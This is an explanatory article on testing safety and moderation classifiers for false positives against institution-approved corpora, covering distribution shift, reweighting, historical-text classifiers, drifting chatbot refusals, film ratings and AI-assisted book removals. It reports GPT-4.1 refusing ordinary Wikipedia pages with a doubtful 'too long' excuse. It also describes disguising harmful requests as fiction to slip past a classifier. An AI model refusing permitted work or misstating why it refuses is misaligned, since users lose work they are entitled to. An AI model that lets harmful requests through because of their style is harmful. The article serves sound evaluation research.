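The corrected rate is still uncertain. With 30 flags on 200 dialect texts, the Wilson interval for the dialect rate runs from about 11 to 21 percent, so the overall rate could be between 2.9 and 4.9 percent, even if the tester knows the rate for standard English exactly. Drawing extra dialect books from the catalogue would narrow the range. But the tester also has to know how common dialect is in acceptable writing as a whole, and assume that the classifier treats published and unpublished dialect alike. That assumption could be wrong, because publishers may well have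 chosen the milder examples.

Weighting can't help with writing that the catalogue doesn't contain. To cover that writing, testers can ask communities to contribute texts they would want a classifier to let through, such as posts, song lyrics and local magazines. They should report the flag rate on these texts separately, because mixing 500 of them with 10,000 library books would give an average that depends mainly on how many of each the tester happened to collect.

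Using community-chosen texts means someone again has to decide which texts are acceptable, a problem that approved corpora were supposed to solve. Volunteers may not represent everyone's views, and the annotators in the slur study disagreed even though they belonged to the same groups. A majority vote would hide such disagreement. A tester could instead have several community members judge each text, then report one false positive rate for texts that all of them would allow and another for texts that only most of them would. A high rate on the texts that all of them would allow would be strong evidence of overreach, even though no publisher or library had approved those texts.

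## From finished works to prompts and generated text

Publishers, broadcasters and courts approve finished works, but a chatbot's classifier mostly scores prompts of a line or two, often with typing errors, and the answers the chatbot has just written. Even a tester who sampled novels perfectly would have to show that an error rate measured on novels applies to these prompts and answers. This difference between the texts in a test and the texts in use is called distribution shift.

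### Three forms of shift

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, list several forms of shift. Three of them matter most here:

- **Different texts** (covariate shift). The mix of texts changes, but the correct label for each text stays the same. For example, the test has novels and the live traffic has homework questions.
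- **A different share of harmful texts** (class-prior shift). An approved corpus has very few harmful texts, while live traffic may have more.
- **A different meaning for the same text** (class-posterior shift, or concept shift). The words are identical, but the correct label changes.

A different share of harmful texts does the least damage to this kind of test, because the false positive rate depends only on acceptable texts and stays the same if nothing else changes. But in the earlier example of 100,000 posts, precision would rise from 19 to 71 percent if 3 percent of the posts were harmful instead of 0.3 percent. A tester can't determine from an approved corpus which of those figures applies.

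A change of meaning is much harder to deal with. Suppose a man in a crime novel says, "My wife takes heart pills every night. How many would it take, and would a doctor notice?" Most editors would accept the line, because readers know that a character is speaking and expect to find out what happens to him. But the same two sentences look like a request for help with a murder if someone types them into a chatbot with nothing else.

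A classifier that receives only those two sentences must give them the same score in both cases, so it will either flag the novel or pass the request. More training can't solve this, because the sentences don't contain the information that separates the two cases. The classifier needs the surrounding page or the rest of the conversation. A tester who counts a flag on the sentences alone as a mistake wrongly assumes, in this case, that the novel's label also applies to the chatbot request.

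### Reweighting an approved corpus

If only the mix of texts has changed, the tester can correct for it by weighting, as with the dialect books in the library catalogue. The weight for each text in the corpus is:

weight = share of live traffic made up of this kind of text ÷ share of the corpus made up of it

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this approach to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Very large weights can make a result unstable, because a few texts then dominate it. Shimodaira also proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes them less extreme but leaves some of the shift uncorrected.

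Suppose a chatbot's harmless traffic is 70 percent everyday requests, 20 percent fiction and 10 percent medical text. A tester has 10,000 approved passages, 9,000 from novels and 1,000 from medical books. The classifier wrongly flags 8 percent of the novel passages and 4 percent of the medical ones, a total of 760, or 7.6 percent of the corpus.

| Kind of text | Share of harmless traffic | Share of corpus | Weight | False positive rate | Contribution to the total |
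|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 70% | 0% | Undefined | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fiction | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 8% | 1.6 points |
| Medical | 10% | 10% | 1 | 4% | 0.4 points |

After weighting, fiction and medical text contribute 2.0 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. The corpus contains no examples of the other 70 percent of traffic, so weighting cannot estimate its contribution, because the weight would be 70 percent divided by zero.

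The overall rate is 2.0 percent only if the classifier never wrongly flags an everyday request. If it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of them, the overall rate is 2.35 percent, and if it wrongly flags 5 percent, the overall rate is 5.5 percent. Dividing 2.0 percent by the 30 percent of traffic that the corpus covers gives 6.7 percent, which is the rate for fiction and medical text together, not for the whole service.

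Fang and colleagues proved that, in general, reweighting estimates the error correctly when the reference data include every kind of text found in use, and underestimates it when they don't. The 2.0 percent is therefore a lower bound. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adds that, for kinds of text missing from the reference data, the difference between the old labels and the new ones isn't well defined.

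Fang and colleagues propose reweighting the old data where they cover the new data and using fresh labelled data for the rest. In the example, the tester could have people label a random sample of everyday requests. A thousand of these would improve the estimate of the overall rate more than another million pages of fiction. If the classifier flags 5 of 1,000 harmless requests, the Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The overall rate would then be between about 2.1 and 2.8 percent, if the other two rates are exactly right.

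Developers can take those prompts from their own logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of how new ChatGPT models will behave, based on real conversations with earlier ones. The results suggest that using only the most recent conversations may reduce error from changing traffic. Outsiders rarely have such logs, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, which has a million ChatGPT conversations. An analysis cited in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 30 percent of WildChat requests involved creative writing, which gives testers a reason to treat fiction as a substantial part of chatbot use.

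However, the 8 percent in the table's fiction row was measured on novels, and it may be wrong for both the requests and the answers in live traffic. Reweighting assumes that the classifier treats fiction in live traffic as it treats fiction in the corpus. A prompt such as "write a sad scene about a soldier's death" asks for a story but reads nothing like one. The chatbot's answer is closer to a novel, though the comparison of real and generated television scripts suggested that machine-written fiction can also differ from human-written fiction.

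### What weights can't repair

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested repairs for two forms of shift on a system that sorts users' requests by purpose and acts only when it is confident enough. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 percent of traffic, its precision fell to 75.3 percent. Exact reweighting raised precision to 93.5 percent, but the system then acted on only 45.5 percent of requests.

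The results were worse when the requests looked the same but the right answers had changed. Weights based on how common each kind of request is had "no corrective signal", because the mix of requests hadn't changed. After a small change in the right answers, new labels brought precision back to 91.3 percent but roughly halved the share of requests the system acted on. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system acted on no requests.

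The line about the heart pills is an example of this second type of shift. A tester could match the corpus to live traffic in vocabulary and length and still have the wrong labels. To get the right labels, someone has to judge the texts as messages to a chatbot.

### Old books and newspapers

The clearest case of a classifier failing on unfamiliar text comes from *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Arnett, Jones and colleagues wanted to filter Common Corpus, a large collection of public domain and openly licensed text for training AI, assembled by the French company PleIAs. Many of its books and newspapers date from the 18th and 19th centuries, and the software that converted the scanned pages into text misread some of the letters.

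The researchers first tried existing toxicity classifiers. They printed several passages that received extremely high scores from one of these, which its developers had trained on modern web text:

- A passage from the Bible about which meat to eat and how much of the harvest to set aside scored 0.99.
- A newspaper report about a drunken man who cut his mother's throat also scored 0.99.
- A French text about the inscription on a church bell, full of capital letters and garbled accents, scored 0.97.
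- A newspaper page combined advice on managing workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a report on the census. It contained the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and compared the number of census takers to the army.

Flagging the church bell text is an obvious mistake under any policy. Flagging the murder report is more debatable, since it describes a killing and quotes a death threat. Arnett and colleagues wanted to keep the report because it doesn't promote violence, but a policy that covers all descriptions of violence would justify flagging it.

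The researchers concluded from examples like these that the classifier reacted to capital letters, scanning errors, archaic wording and words such as "fear" and "army". That is plausible, and the filters run on old court opinions may have had similar trouble with dated language. But the researchers didn't test the causes separately, for example by putting the bell inscription into lower case, correcting its accents and scoring it again after each change. They also chose their examples from the highest scores, so the examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

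Word lists do no better on this material. One common list of "bad words" includes "bitch", but in one set of historical newspapers the word always referred to a female dog or another animal.

Newer systems can still react to single words. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that an untuned model put the chance of a violation above 88 percent for questions containing sensitive words, even when the rest of the wording marked them as ordinary inquiries. A classifier trained for the task flagged only 1 of 238 harmless questions. But those questions came from the kind of material it was built for, so the result doesn't show how it would handle an old newspaper.

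### How Arnett and colleagues built Celadon

Since the existing classifiers didn't suit old text, Arnett and colleagues trained their own, called Celadon:

1. People rated about 15 passages from historical American newspapers. They gave each one a score from 0 to 3 for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and disability, and for violence.
2. The researchers compared three language models with these ratings. Claude 3 Haiku tended to score too high and GPT-3.5 too low, so they chose Llama 3.1 and refined its instructions until its scores fitted the human ones.
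3. Llama rated 2 million passages from 13 collections.
4. The researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of those passages, leaving out many of the harmless ones so that they wouldn't swamp the rest.

They then tested Celadon on another 133,000 passages. Its weighted accuracy, which keeps the very common zero scores from dominating the result, was between 70 and 75 percent in every category. But Llama had also supplied the test labels, so these figures measure how well Celadon imitates Llama, not how often either model agrees with people.

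Only about 15 passages connect the results to human judgement. Even if Llama had matched the annotators on all of them, it could still disagree with them on as many as 18 percent of similar passages, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't afford to have people check the rest.

Some of the human ratings are also odd. A column advising women to skip rope and play tennis to stay slim got a 3 for gender bias, a score meant for text that openly promotes hatred or the superiority of one group. A report about "four drunken Indians" got a 0 for bias about origin, although the annotators themselves described its portrayal of Native Americans as derogatory. The 0 may be a mistake, but even one mistake matters with so few examples.

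Arnett and colleagues allowed for some of these errors by setting lenient thresholds. They added up the five scores, for a maximum of 15, and left a passage alone if the total was 3 or less and no single score was 3. Passages with somewhat higher totals got a content warning, and those with 7 or more went to a language model, which could rewrite them. They considered removing too much almost as bad as removing too little, because there is far less digitised historical text than web text.

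Langlais and colleagues report that Celadon filtered Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens, before its release. More than half of the tokens are in the public domain. Celadon can rate 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama, so its use shows that a small specialised classifier is practical at this scale, though not that it is accurate. The paper gives no count of the passages that Celadon removed or changed, and no comparison with human judgement on a larger sample.

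It also warns that Celadon may not work on web text unless someone adapts it. Training on old books therefore only changed which kinds of text are unfamiliar to the classifier. A low error rate on Victorian novels would be no better a guide to Celadon's performance on chatbot prompts than the web classifier's error rate was to its performance on the Bible.

Some high scores on old text will also be correct. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026), which describes a newer collection of historical newspapers, includes a notice that some of the material is racist or sexist.

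### Systems that change between tests

Anyone can download the web classifier that failed on the church bell and repeat the test, but commercial systems can change while a tester is still writing up the results. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* by running the same texts repeatedly.

Researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and used a fixed version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. From July to September 2025, they regularly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the pages, testing DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Counting DeepSeek's two languages separately, four of the five systems changed how often they refused.

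Some of the changes were large and unannounced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent. Each topic had only about ten pages, so a few refusals could change the percentage a lot. GPT-5's increase came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

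A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so two pages could switch by chance. To check, the researchers gave several pages to GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen, 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the earlier runs. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. They report no similar check for the pages about Israel, so the evidence for those is weaker.

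Not all of these refusals are judgements about harm. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text as a reason. That explanation is doubtful, since the model refused one page as too long but repeated more than 380 longer pages.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.4 percent of the pages, mostly for violence, including a biography of Joe Biden that mentioned the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. It was the only system that stayed constant between OpenAI's public updates, so the study is strong evidence of unannounced changes in chatbots but not in standalone classifiers. Standalone classifiers can change this way too, however, as Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it.

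An approved corpus is well suited to tracking changes in a classifier because its texts stay the same. If a classifier flags 1 percent of a set of novels in March and 4 percent of the same novels in June, the novels can't be the reason. The tester should record the date and model version, run each text several times and repeat the whole test regularly. Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test every week would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in fees, and that adding enough repeat runs to measure chance variation could make it cost a hundred times as much.

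A classifier's error rate can change even if nobody changes the classifier. Some safety systems use a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when a developer updates the language model but keeps the old probe, the probe's scores shift and the old threshold no longer gives the intended error rate. The paper points out that the false positive rate depends only on the scores of benign texts. A developer could therefore rescore an approved corpus after each update and reset the threshold, at least for the kinds of text in the corpus.

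The traffic that classifiers receive also changes. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give this as one of two reasons that safety classifiers often fail in use. The other is that classifiers follow the policy they learned in training instead of the one their user wants. Automatic alarms can help detect changes in traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested an alarm on changes such as paraphrased text and text that switches between languages. The alarm detected the shift in 694 of 800 tests without also going off on unchanged traffic, and its false alarm rate was between 2 and 10 percent, depending on the classifier.

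Such an alarm shows that the traffic looks different, but not whether more of the flags are wrong. It can easily miss a change in meaning. In the experiments by Priye and colleagues, monitoring with 2,000 checks caught a small change in meaning only 11.3 percent of the time.

### Exempting text because of its style

A developer who learns that a classifier wrongly flags 8 percent of fiction may be tempted to make it more lenient towards text that reads like fiction. On an approved corpus, the change would look like a complete success. If the rate for fiction fell from 8 to 1 percent, the known part of the overall rate in the earlier example would fall from 2.0 to 0.6 percentage points.

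But people can disguise a harmful request as fiction or scholarship, and they will have more reason to do so once it works. As a made-up example, suppose the classifier originally catches 80 percent of harmful requests in any style, and the exemption cuts this to 20 percent for those written as fiction. If a tenth of harmful requests are written as fiction, overall recall falls from 80 to 74 percent. If users learn about the exemption and that share rises to half, recall falls to 50 percent. A test on published novels would not detect this loss, however large, because nobody wrote those novels to get past a classifier.

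This is also why leniency is safer for an archive than for a chatbot. The journalists whose work Celadon rates had never heard of it, and they can't rewrite their articles in response to its thresholds.

An institution's approval of a work doesn't extend to everything written in the same style. A developer can reduce false positives on fiction more safely by training the classifier to recognise what a text would help someone do than by training it to treat literary style as a sign of safety. For example, a scene in which a character makes a poison can be frightening without containing a usable method. The matched pairs of harmless and harmful scenes described earlier would show whether the classifier had learned to spot a usable method or only to pass text that has dialogue and chapter headings.

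A developer could also exempt exact copies of approved works by matching them against a catalogue. This would be much harder to exploit than an exemption for a style, and it would help someone who wants a summary of a published novel. But it would not help a novelist with an unpublished manuscript, and the developer would have to leave hazardous works, such as the H5N1 papers, out of the catalogue.

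## When institutions disagree

A tester who builds a catalogue of approved works has to decide whose approval counts. Institutions in different countries often reach different verdicts on the same film, court record or book. A single institution can also change its mind, as the US biosecurity board did about the H5N1 papers. A classifier's measured false positive rate therefore depends partly on which institution's approvals the tester uses.

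### The same films in nine countries

*The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) compares the ratings that nine countries gave to mainstream films, mostly from Hollywood, between 1996 and 2000. It converts each rating into the youngest recommended age for watching without a parent. The table compares each of seven countries with the United States, using only films that both had rated.

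| Country | Films | Average age there | Average US age for the same films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 156 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| United Kingdom | 135 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Germany | 136 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Sweden | 107 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| Hong Kong | 73 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| Spain | 122 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| France | 93 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

Some of the difference comes from the rating scales. The researchers counted an American PG as age 10, although a PG rating bars nobody. But the gap is also large at the stricter end, where that choice doesn't matter. The American, British and Australian boards each restricted more than half of the films to ages 14 and over, compared with 30 percent in Germany and 14 percent in Spain.

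The French average looks too low. The paper also reports that France opened 66 percent of the films to all ages, and the lowest French restriction was 12, so the average should be at least 4. Italy's figures conflict in the same way. These conflicts matter because the paper's most striking result is that boards with experts in fields such as psychology set ages about eight years lower than boards without them, and only France and Italy had such experts. The result could reflect a mistake in the data or anything else those countries share.

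A tester can't make the American and Australian film boards agree by moving the age cutoff, because neither is simply stricter than the other. The American board rated both *Godzilla* and the romantic comedy *My Best Friend's Wedding* PG-13, but Australia recommended *Godzilla* from age 10 and *My Best Friend's Wedding* from 15.

The boards also care about different things. In *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, Follows measured the correlation between ratings in 44 countries and the sexual content of 5,918 films, and later did the same for violence. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rose exactly in step with the content, and 0 would mean no relation.

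| Country | Correlation with sex | Correlation with violence |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Norway | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Singapore | 0.56 | 0.37 |

These figures show what a board responds to but don't measure how strict it is. They are also slightly circular, because Follows based his content measures partly on the boards' own data. But Price, Palsson and Gentile found a similar pattern in over 1,000 films using content scores from two independent review companies. Scandinavian countries put the least weight on sex and the most on violence. Among English-speaking countries, the United States put the most weight on profanity and the least on violence.

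If two testers ran the same classifier on the same films, the one using Swedish ratings would therefore tend to find that it overreaches on sex, while the one using American ratings would be more likely to find that it overreaches on violence.

### The same board in different decades

*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* examined 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found that the American ratings board became more lenient about violence over time, but found no such change for sexual content. The board gave PG-13 ratings to violent films that it would once have rated R.

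The trend continued after 2006. According to *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, gun violence in popular PG-13 films had more than doubled since 1985, and by 2012 it was more frequent than in R-rated films. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center announced the original study in 2013, it said gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled.

The head of the ratings board defended these decisions by arguing that comic-book violence is less realistic and less graphic. PG-13 films do tend to leave out the blood and suffering. But a plot summary that reads "he shoots his way out, killing twenty guards" doesn't show whether anyone bled, so a text classifier lacks the information that led to the film's milder rating.

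The films have changed too. Ohio State University's *A rising trend of ‘murderous verbs’ in movies over 50 years* (2025) describes a study of subtitles from more than 160,000 films, which found that talk of murder and killing had increased. The same classifier could therefore flag recent scripts more often than old ones.

The British board has lowered *Fight Club* from 18 to 15 and raised *Ratatouille* from U, its rating for all ages, to PG, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Mary Poppins rating raised from U to PG because of ‘discriminatory language’*. *Mary Poppins* kept its U in 2013, but in 2024 the board raised it to PG because a character twice uses "hottentots", a derogatory term for a southern African people. BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024) explains that the guidelines rarely allow discriminatory language at U unless the film clearly disapproves of it. If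 a classifier for young children had flagged the word, it would have disagreed with the board's rating in 2013 and agreed with it in 2024.

The board reconsiders an old film only when a distributor resubmits it. Its catalogue therefore mixes current ratings with some that are decades old, so a tester should record the date of each rating.

### Names in court judgments

Courts disagree about privacy more than about language. Henderson and colleagues compared what courts in four countries reveal about the people in a case:

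| Courts | Civil cases | Criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Names public unless a judge seals the case | Defendants' names public |
| Canadian | Open by default, with rare exceptions | Public, but courts may seal a record after a period of good behaviour |
| Chinese | Names public except in certain kinds of case | Names public |
| German | Judgments omit all identifying information | Confidential from three to five years after the sentence ends |

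All four systems protect children's identities to some degree, and none normally publishes dates of birth, bank account numbers or identity numbers. A classifier that permits those details departs from the practice of all four.

Overreach on names is harder to test because American courts usually publish litigants' names in civil judgments, while German courts usually remove them. A privacy classifier that blocks every litigant's name would flag nearly all the American judgments and almost none of the German ones. The low German rate wouldn't mean that the classifier was well judged, because an approved corpus can reveal overreach only on material that the institution lets through.

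Henderson and colleagues would base the minimum for AI developers on the American rules, since that system leans furthest towards openness. Beyond that minimum, they recommend that developers start from the jurisdiction whose values are closest to their own. This is sensible, but it requires developers to choose the values before the corpus can supply any labels.

### Books that some school libraries removed

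School libraries disagree about individual books, even within the same state. Italie (2026), in *PEN America*, reports that the free-expression group PEN America counted 11,982 removals from US public schools in the past school year, the highest total in the five years of the count. The removals affected 7,370 works. Texas accounted for more than 8,000 removals, according to Texas Public Radio's *PEN America reports record school book bans* (2026). A year earlier, PEN America had recorded 6,870 removals in 87 districts, and CSBA's *The state of book censorship in US schools* notes that none were in California.

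The totals depend on what counts as a removal. PEN America includes books that a school withdrew only briefly. The American Library Association counts only permanent removals, and its most recent annual figure was about 5,600.

Neither count shows how many libraries kept each book. *Sold*, a novel about a girl trafficked into sexual slavery, had the most removals, with 25. The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts, so the libraries that kept the book may far outnumber those that removed it. A tester who counted a book as unacceptable after a single removal could let one district overrule all the others.

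### Mason City asks ChatGPT

An Iowa law that took effect in July 2023 required school library books to be age-appropriate and free of any description or depiction of a sex act. Officials in the Mason City school district had little experience to draw on. District Administration's *How this Iowa district deployed AI to ban 19 books* reports that no parent there had challenged a book in at least 20 years and that the state had given no clear guidance.

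Staff at an Iowa school district started with lists of commonly challenged books and set aside those challenged for reasons other than sex. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that the assistant superintendent then entered about 50 titles into ChatGPT. *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why* (Hagy, 2023) reports that the district asked ChatGPT whether each book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act" and removed the book if the answer was yes. The district removed 19 books, including *The Handmaid's Tale*.

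The librarians, the legislature and ChatGPT had each answered a different question. The librarians had stocked the books because they thought students would want or need them. The legislature had set a rule about sexual content but hadn't judged any particular title. ChatGPT had to guess how the rule applied from the title alone, so its answer depended on what it had learned about the book during training.

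A novel can be valuable to teenagers and also describe a sex act, so the librarians and the legislature could both be right by their own standards. Their disagreement is then a policy gap, but if ChatGPT said a book contained a sex act and it didn't, that was a classification error. *Friday Night Lights*, a non-fiction book about high school football, may be an example. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the district reversed the book's removal after the newspaper published a story about it, though officials may have been responding to the publicity as much as to the text.

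### AI screening since 2023

PEN America has found that school administrators increasingly rely on AI to decide which books to remove. A new Texas law restricts "inappropriate" library material, and *Texas Schools are Using AI to Screen Library Books* (Price, 2025) cites a newspaper report that Pearland and several other districts were using AI to keep up with the law. *Texas School Administrators Use A.I. To Ban Books* describes a district where AI helped with the first selection and staff then reviewed 40 titles by hand.

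In November 2025, a school in Greater Manchester, England, drew up a list of 193 entries for books and comics with allegedly inappropriate content. Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) reports that the school used AI to write the reasons and considered them "broadly accurate". The list included Michelle Obama's autobiography for racism and political themes. The reasons given for Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Soul Music* were possible sexual material, abuse or substance misuse. The School Libraries Group, part of the UK's professional body for librarians, replied that none of this was true of the book.

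The school disputes that it banned books. A spokesperson told Salford Now (2026) that staff had sorted the books by age and returned them to the shelves, apart from a very small number they judged unsuitable even for older children.

AI screening also weakens the test. If a model has already removed the books it flagged, the remaining catalogue will contain fewer books that a similar classifier would flag. The classifier's results will then appear to match the librarians' choices when they partly match another model's output. Testers should use catalogues from before a library introduced AI screening, or ask the library how it chose its books.

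### Four rules for combining verdicts

In a hypothetical example, a public library, a broadcaster and a school library each judge the same 1,000 short stories, and a classifier flags 120 of them.

| Who approved the story | Stories | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 600 | 6 |
| Public library and broadcaster | 150 | 15 |
| Public library only | 150 | 45 |
| Broadcaster only | 50 | 14 |
| Nobody | 50 | 40 |

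The classifier's false positive rate depends on which stories the tester counts as acceptable:

| Rule | Acceptable stories | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any approval counts | 950 | 80 | 8.4% |
| All must approve | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |
| The public library governs | 900 | 66 | 7.3% |
| The broadcaster governs | 800 | 35 | 4.4% |
| The school library governs | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

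One rule is to treat a text as approved if any institution has approved it. This protects works that only one institution values, but it also lets the most permissive institution set the standard. If a far-right publisher approved a hateful tract, every flag on it would count as a mistake.

If the test set includes only texts that every institution approved, a high flag rate is strong evidence of overreach, as it is for texts that every community member would allow. But a low rate shows little about how the classifier treats disputed works, and the set shrinks as more institutions join. If each institution independently rejected 5 percent of texts, about 60 percent of the corpus would remain with ten institutions and less than 1 percent with a hundred.

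The clearest rule is to follow one chosen institution when institutions disagree. This works well if the institution serves the same people as the classifier. A school homework app, for example, could reasonably follow a school library. The developer should choose the institution before running the test, to avoid picking the one that gives the most flattering result.

**Each audience and jurisdiction gets its own threshold.** In the example, the developer could raise the threshold for adults until the classifier flagged only 18 of the public library's 900 approved stories, or 2 percent. It could lower the threshold for the school to catch more of the 400 stories that the school library refused, of which the classifier currently flags 114. Each audience would then have its own false positive rate and miss rate.

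The fourth rule fits the evidence on film ratings best, but one overall threshold per country wouldn't be enough. Sweden and Singapore differ in how much they care about sex relative to violence, so each country would need its own thresholds for sex and violence. The developer would also have to know roughly who and where its users are.

Chatbots already respond differently to people in different places, but the differences don't clearly follow local standards. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 models from 12 countries. They counted evasive or partial answers as "soft moderation", and found it in 14.3 percent of cases in German and 24.9 percent in Zulu. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics at a 45 percent higher rate when they were sent from India than from Germany. The models are now old, but a developer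 who deliberately sets local thresholds should still check for accidental differences like these.

### Estimating error rates without a known truth

Some statisticians would estimate how often each institution is wrong rather than choose among them. Latent class models do this by assuming that every text has a true label that nobody observes directly. If the institutions make their mistakes independently, they can agree more often than chance only because their judgments depend on the true label, so an institution that often agrees with the others is probably accurate.

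Let u be the share of texts that are truly unacceptable. Judge 1 rejects a share s₁ of the unacceptable texts and a share f₁ of the acceptable ones, and the other judges have their own rates. The share of texts that all three judges reject should then be:

u × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − u) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

Each of the eight possible patterns of verdicts has a similar equation. The eight shares add up to 1, so only seven of the equations are independent. The unknowns also number seven, u and two rates for each judge. Three judges are therefore just enough to solve for them, as long as each judge does better than chance. If one of the judges is the classifier, the solution includes its false positive rate, without anyone labelling a text.

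Dawid and Skene described a practical way to fit such a model in 1979, using doctors who had assessed the same patients:

1. Start with a rough guess at each text's label, such as the majority verdict.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each judge's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

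In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two judges are enough to estimate the judges' error rates if they assess two groups with different shares of positive cases. Each group provides three independent facts, and the six facts match the six unknowns: a share for each group and two error rates for each judge. A tester could use thrillers and gardening books as the two groups. But the method requires each judge to have the same error rates in both groups, and a classifier that reacts to fictional violence will wrongly flag far more thrillers than gardening books.

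### When judges copy each other

The independence assumption fails if institutions reuse each other's verdicts. In March 2024, for example, the BBFC approved a trial that let licensed streaming services use ratings issued by partners such as Netflix. The same rating on five services might then represent only one judgement.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are truly unacceptable. A ratings board correctly judges 90 percent of the acceptable texts and 90 percent of the unacceptable ones, and a second board copies all its verdicts. A classifier is also 90 percent accurate but makes its mistakes independently. Because the boards never disagree, the model estimates that they make no errors and attributes every difference to classifier error.

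The classifier flags 90 of the 820 texts the boards accept, so its estimated false positive rate is 11 percent, close to the true 10 percent. But it also passes 90 of the 180 texts the boards reject, so it is estimated to miss half of all unacceptable texts, when it really misses a tenth.

A classifier can benefit from the same mistake. If its developer trained it to reproduce one board's ratings, the classifier and the board will agree unusually often, and the model will tend to estimate that both are accurate. An independent judge that disagrees with them will appear less accurate than it is.

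### When judges want different things

Shared values can have the same effect as copying. If two film boards restrict sex and a third restricts violence, the model will probably infer a hidden category that resembles "contains sex". It would then treat the third board's decisions about violent films as errors, even if that board applied its own rule perfectly.

With a fourth judge, the tester can partly check whether one hidden label explains the verdicts, because four judges produce 15 independent facts for only nine unknowns. If the fit is poor, the judges may be copying each other or applying different standards. A good fit is less informative, because the hidden label could be anything the judges all respond to, such as swearing.

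The model can't settle a disagreement about values as if it were a factual question about harm. If Germany withholds a litigant's name and the United States publishes it, there is no correct answer that one of them has missed.

### Averaging disagreement or reporting it

Treating disagreement as noise is reasonable when reviewers apply the same rule, because reviewers get tired and overlook scenes. If three independent reviewers are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right 97 percent of the time. A developer also needs a definite label at some point, because a classifier has to either flag a text or pass it.

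The opposing view is that disagreement between institutions is informative, and that averaging can hide it or produce a standard no institution holds. For example, the midpoint between Swedish and Singaporean ratings would suit neither country. The film evidence supports this view, because the differences follow regional patterns across thousands of films, which random mistakes would not produce.

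Institutions may disagree because their judgments are inconsistent or because their standards differ. To find out how much each contributes, testers can ask an institution to judge some of the same texts again without seeing its first verdicts. If it often contradicts itself, much of its disagreement with others may be noise. If it is consistent but still differs from another institution on one kind of content, the two probably have different standards.

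It makes sense to average repeated judgements within an institution and to report differences between institutions separately. In the invented example, the classifier flagged 1 percent of the stories that all three institutions approved and 21 percent of those they disputed. From these figures, a developer can see that there is little to fix among the stories all three approved, and that most of the argument about overreach will be over the disputed ones.
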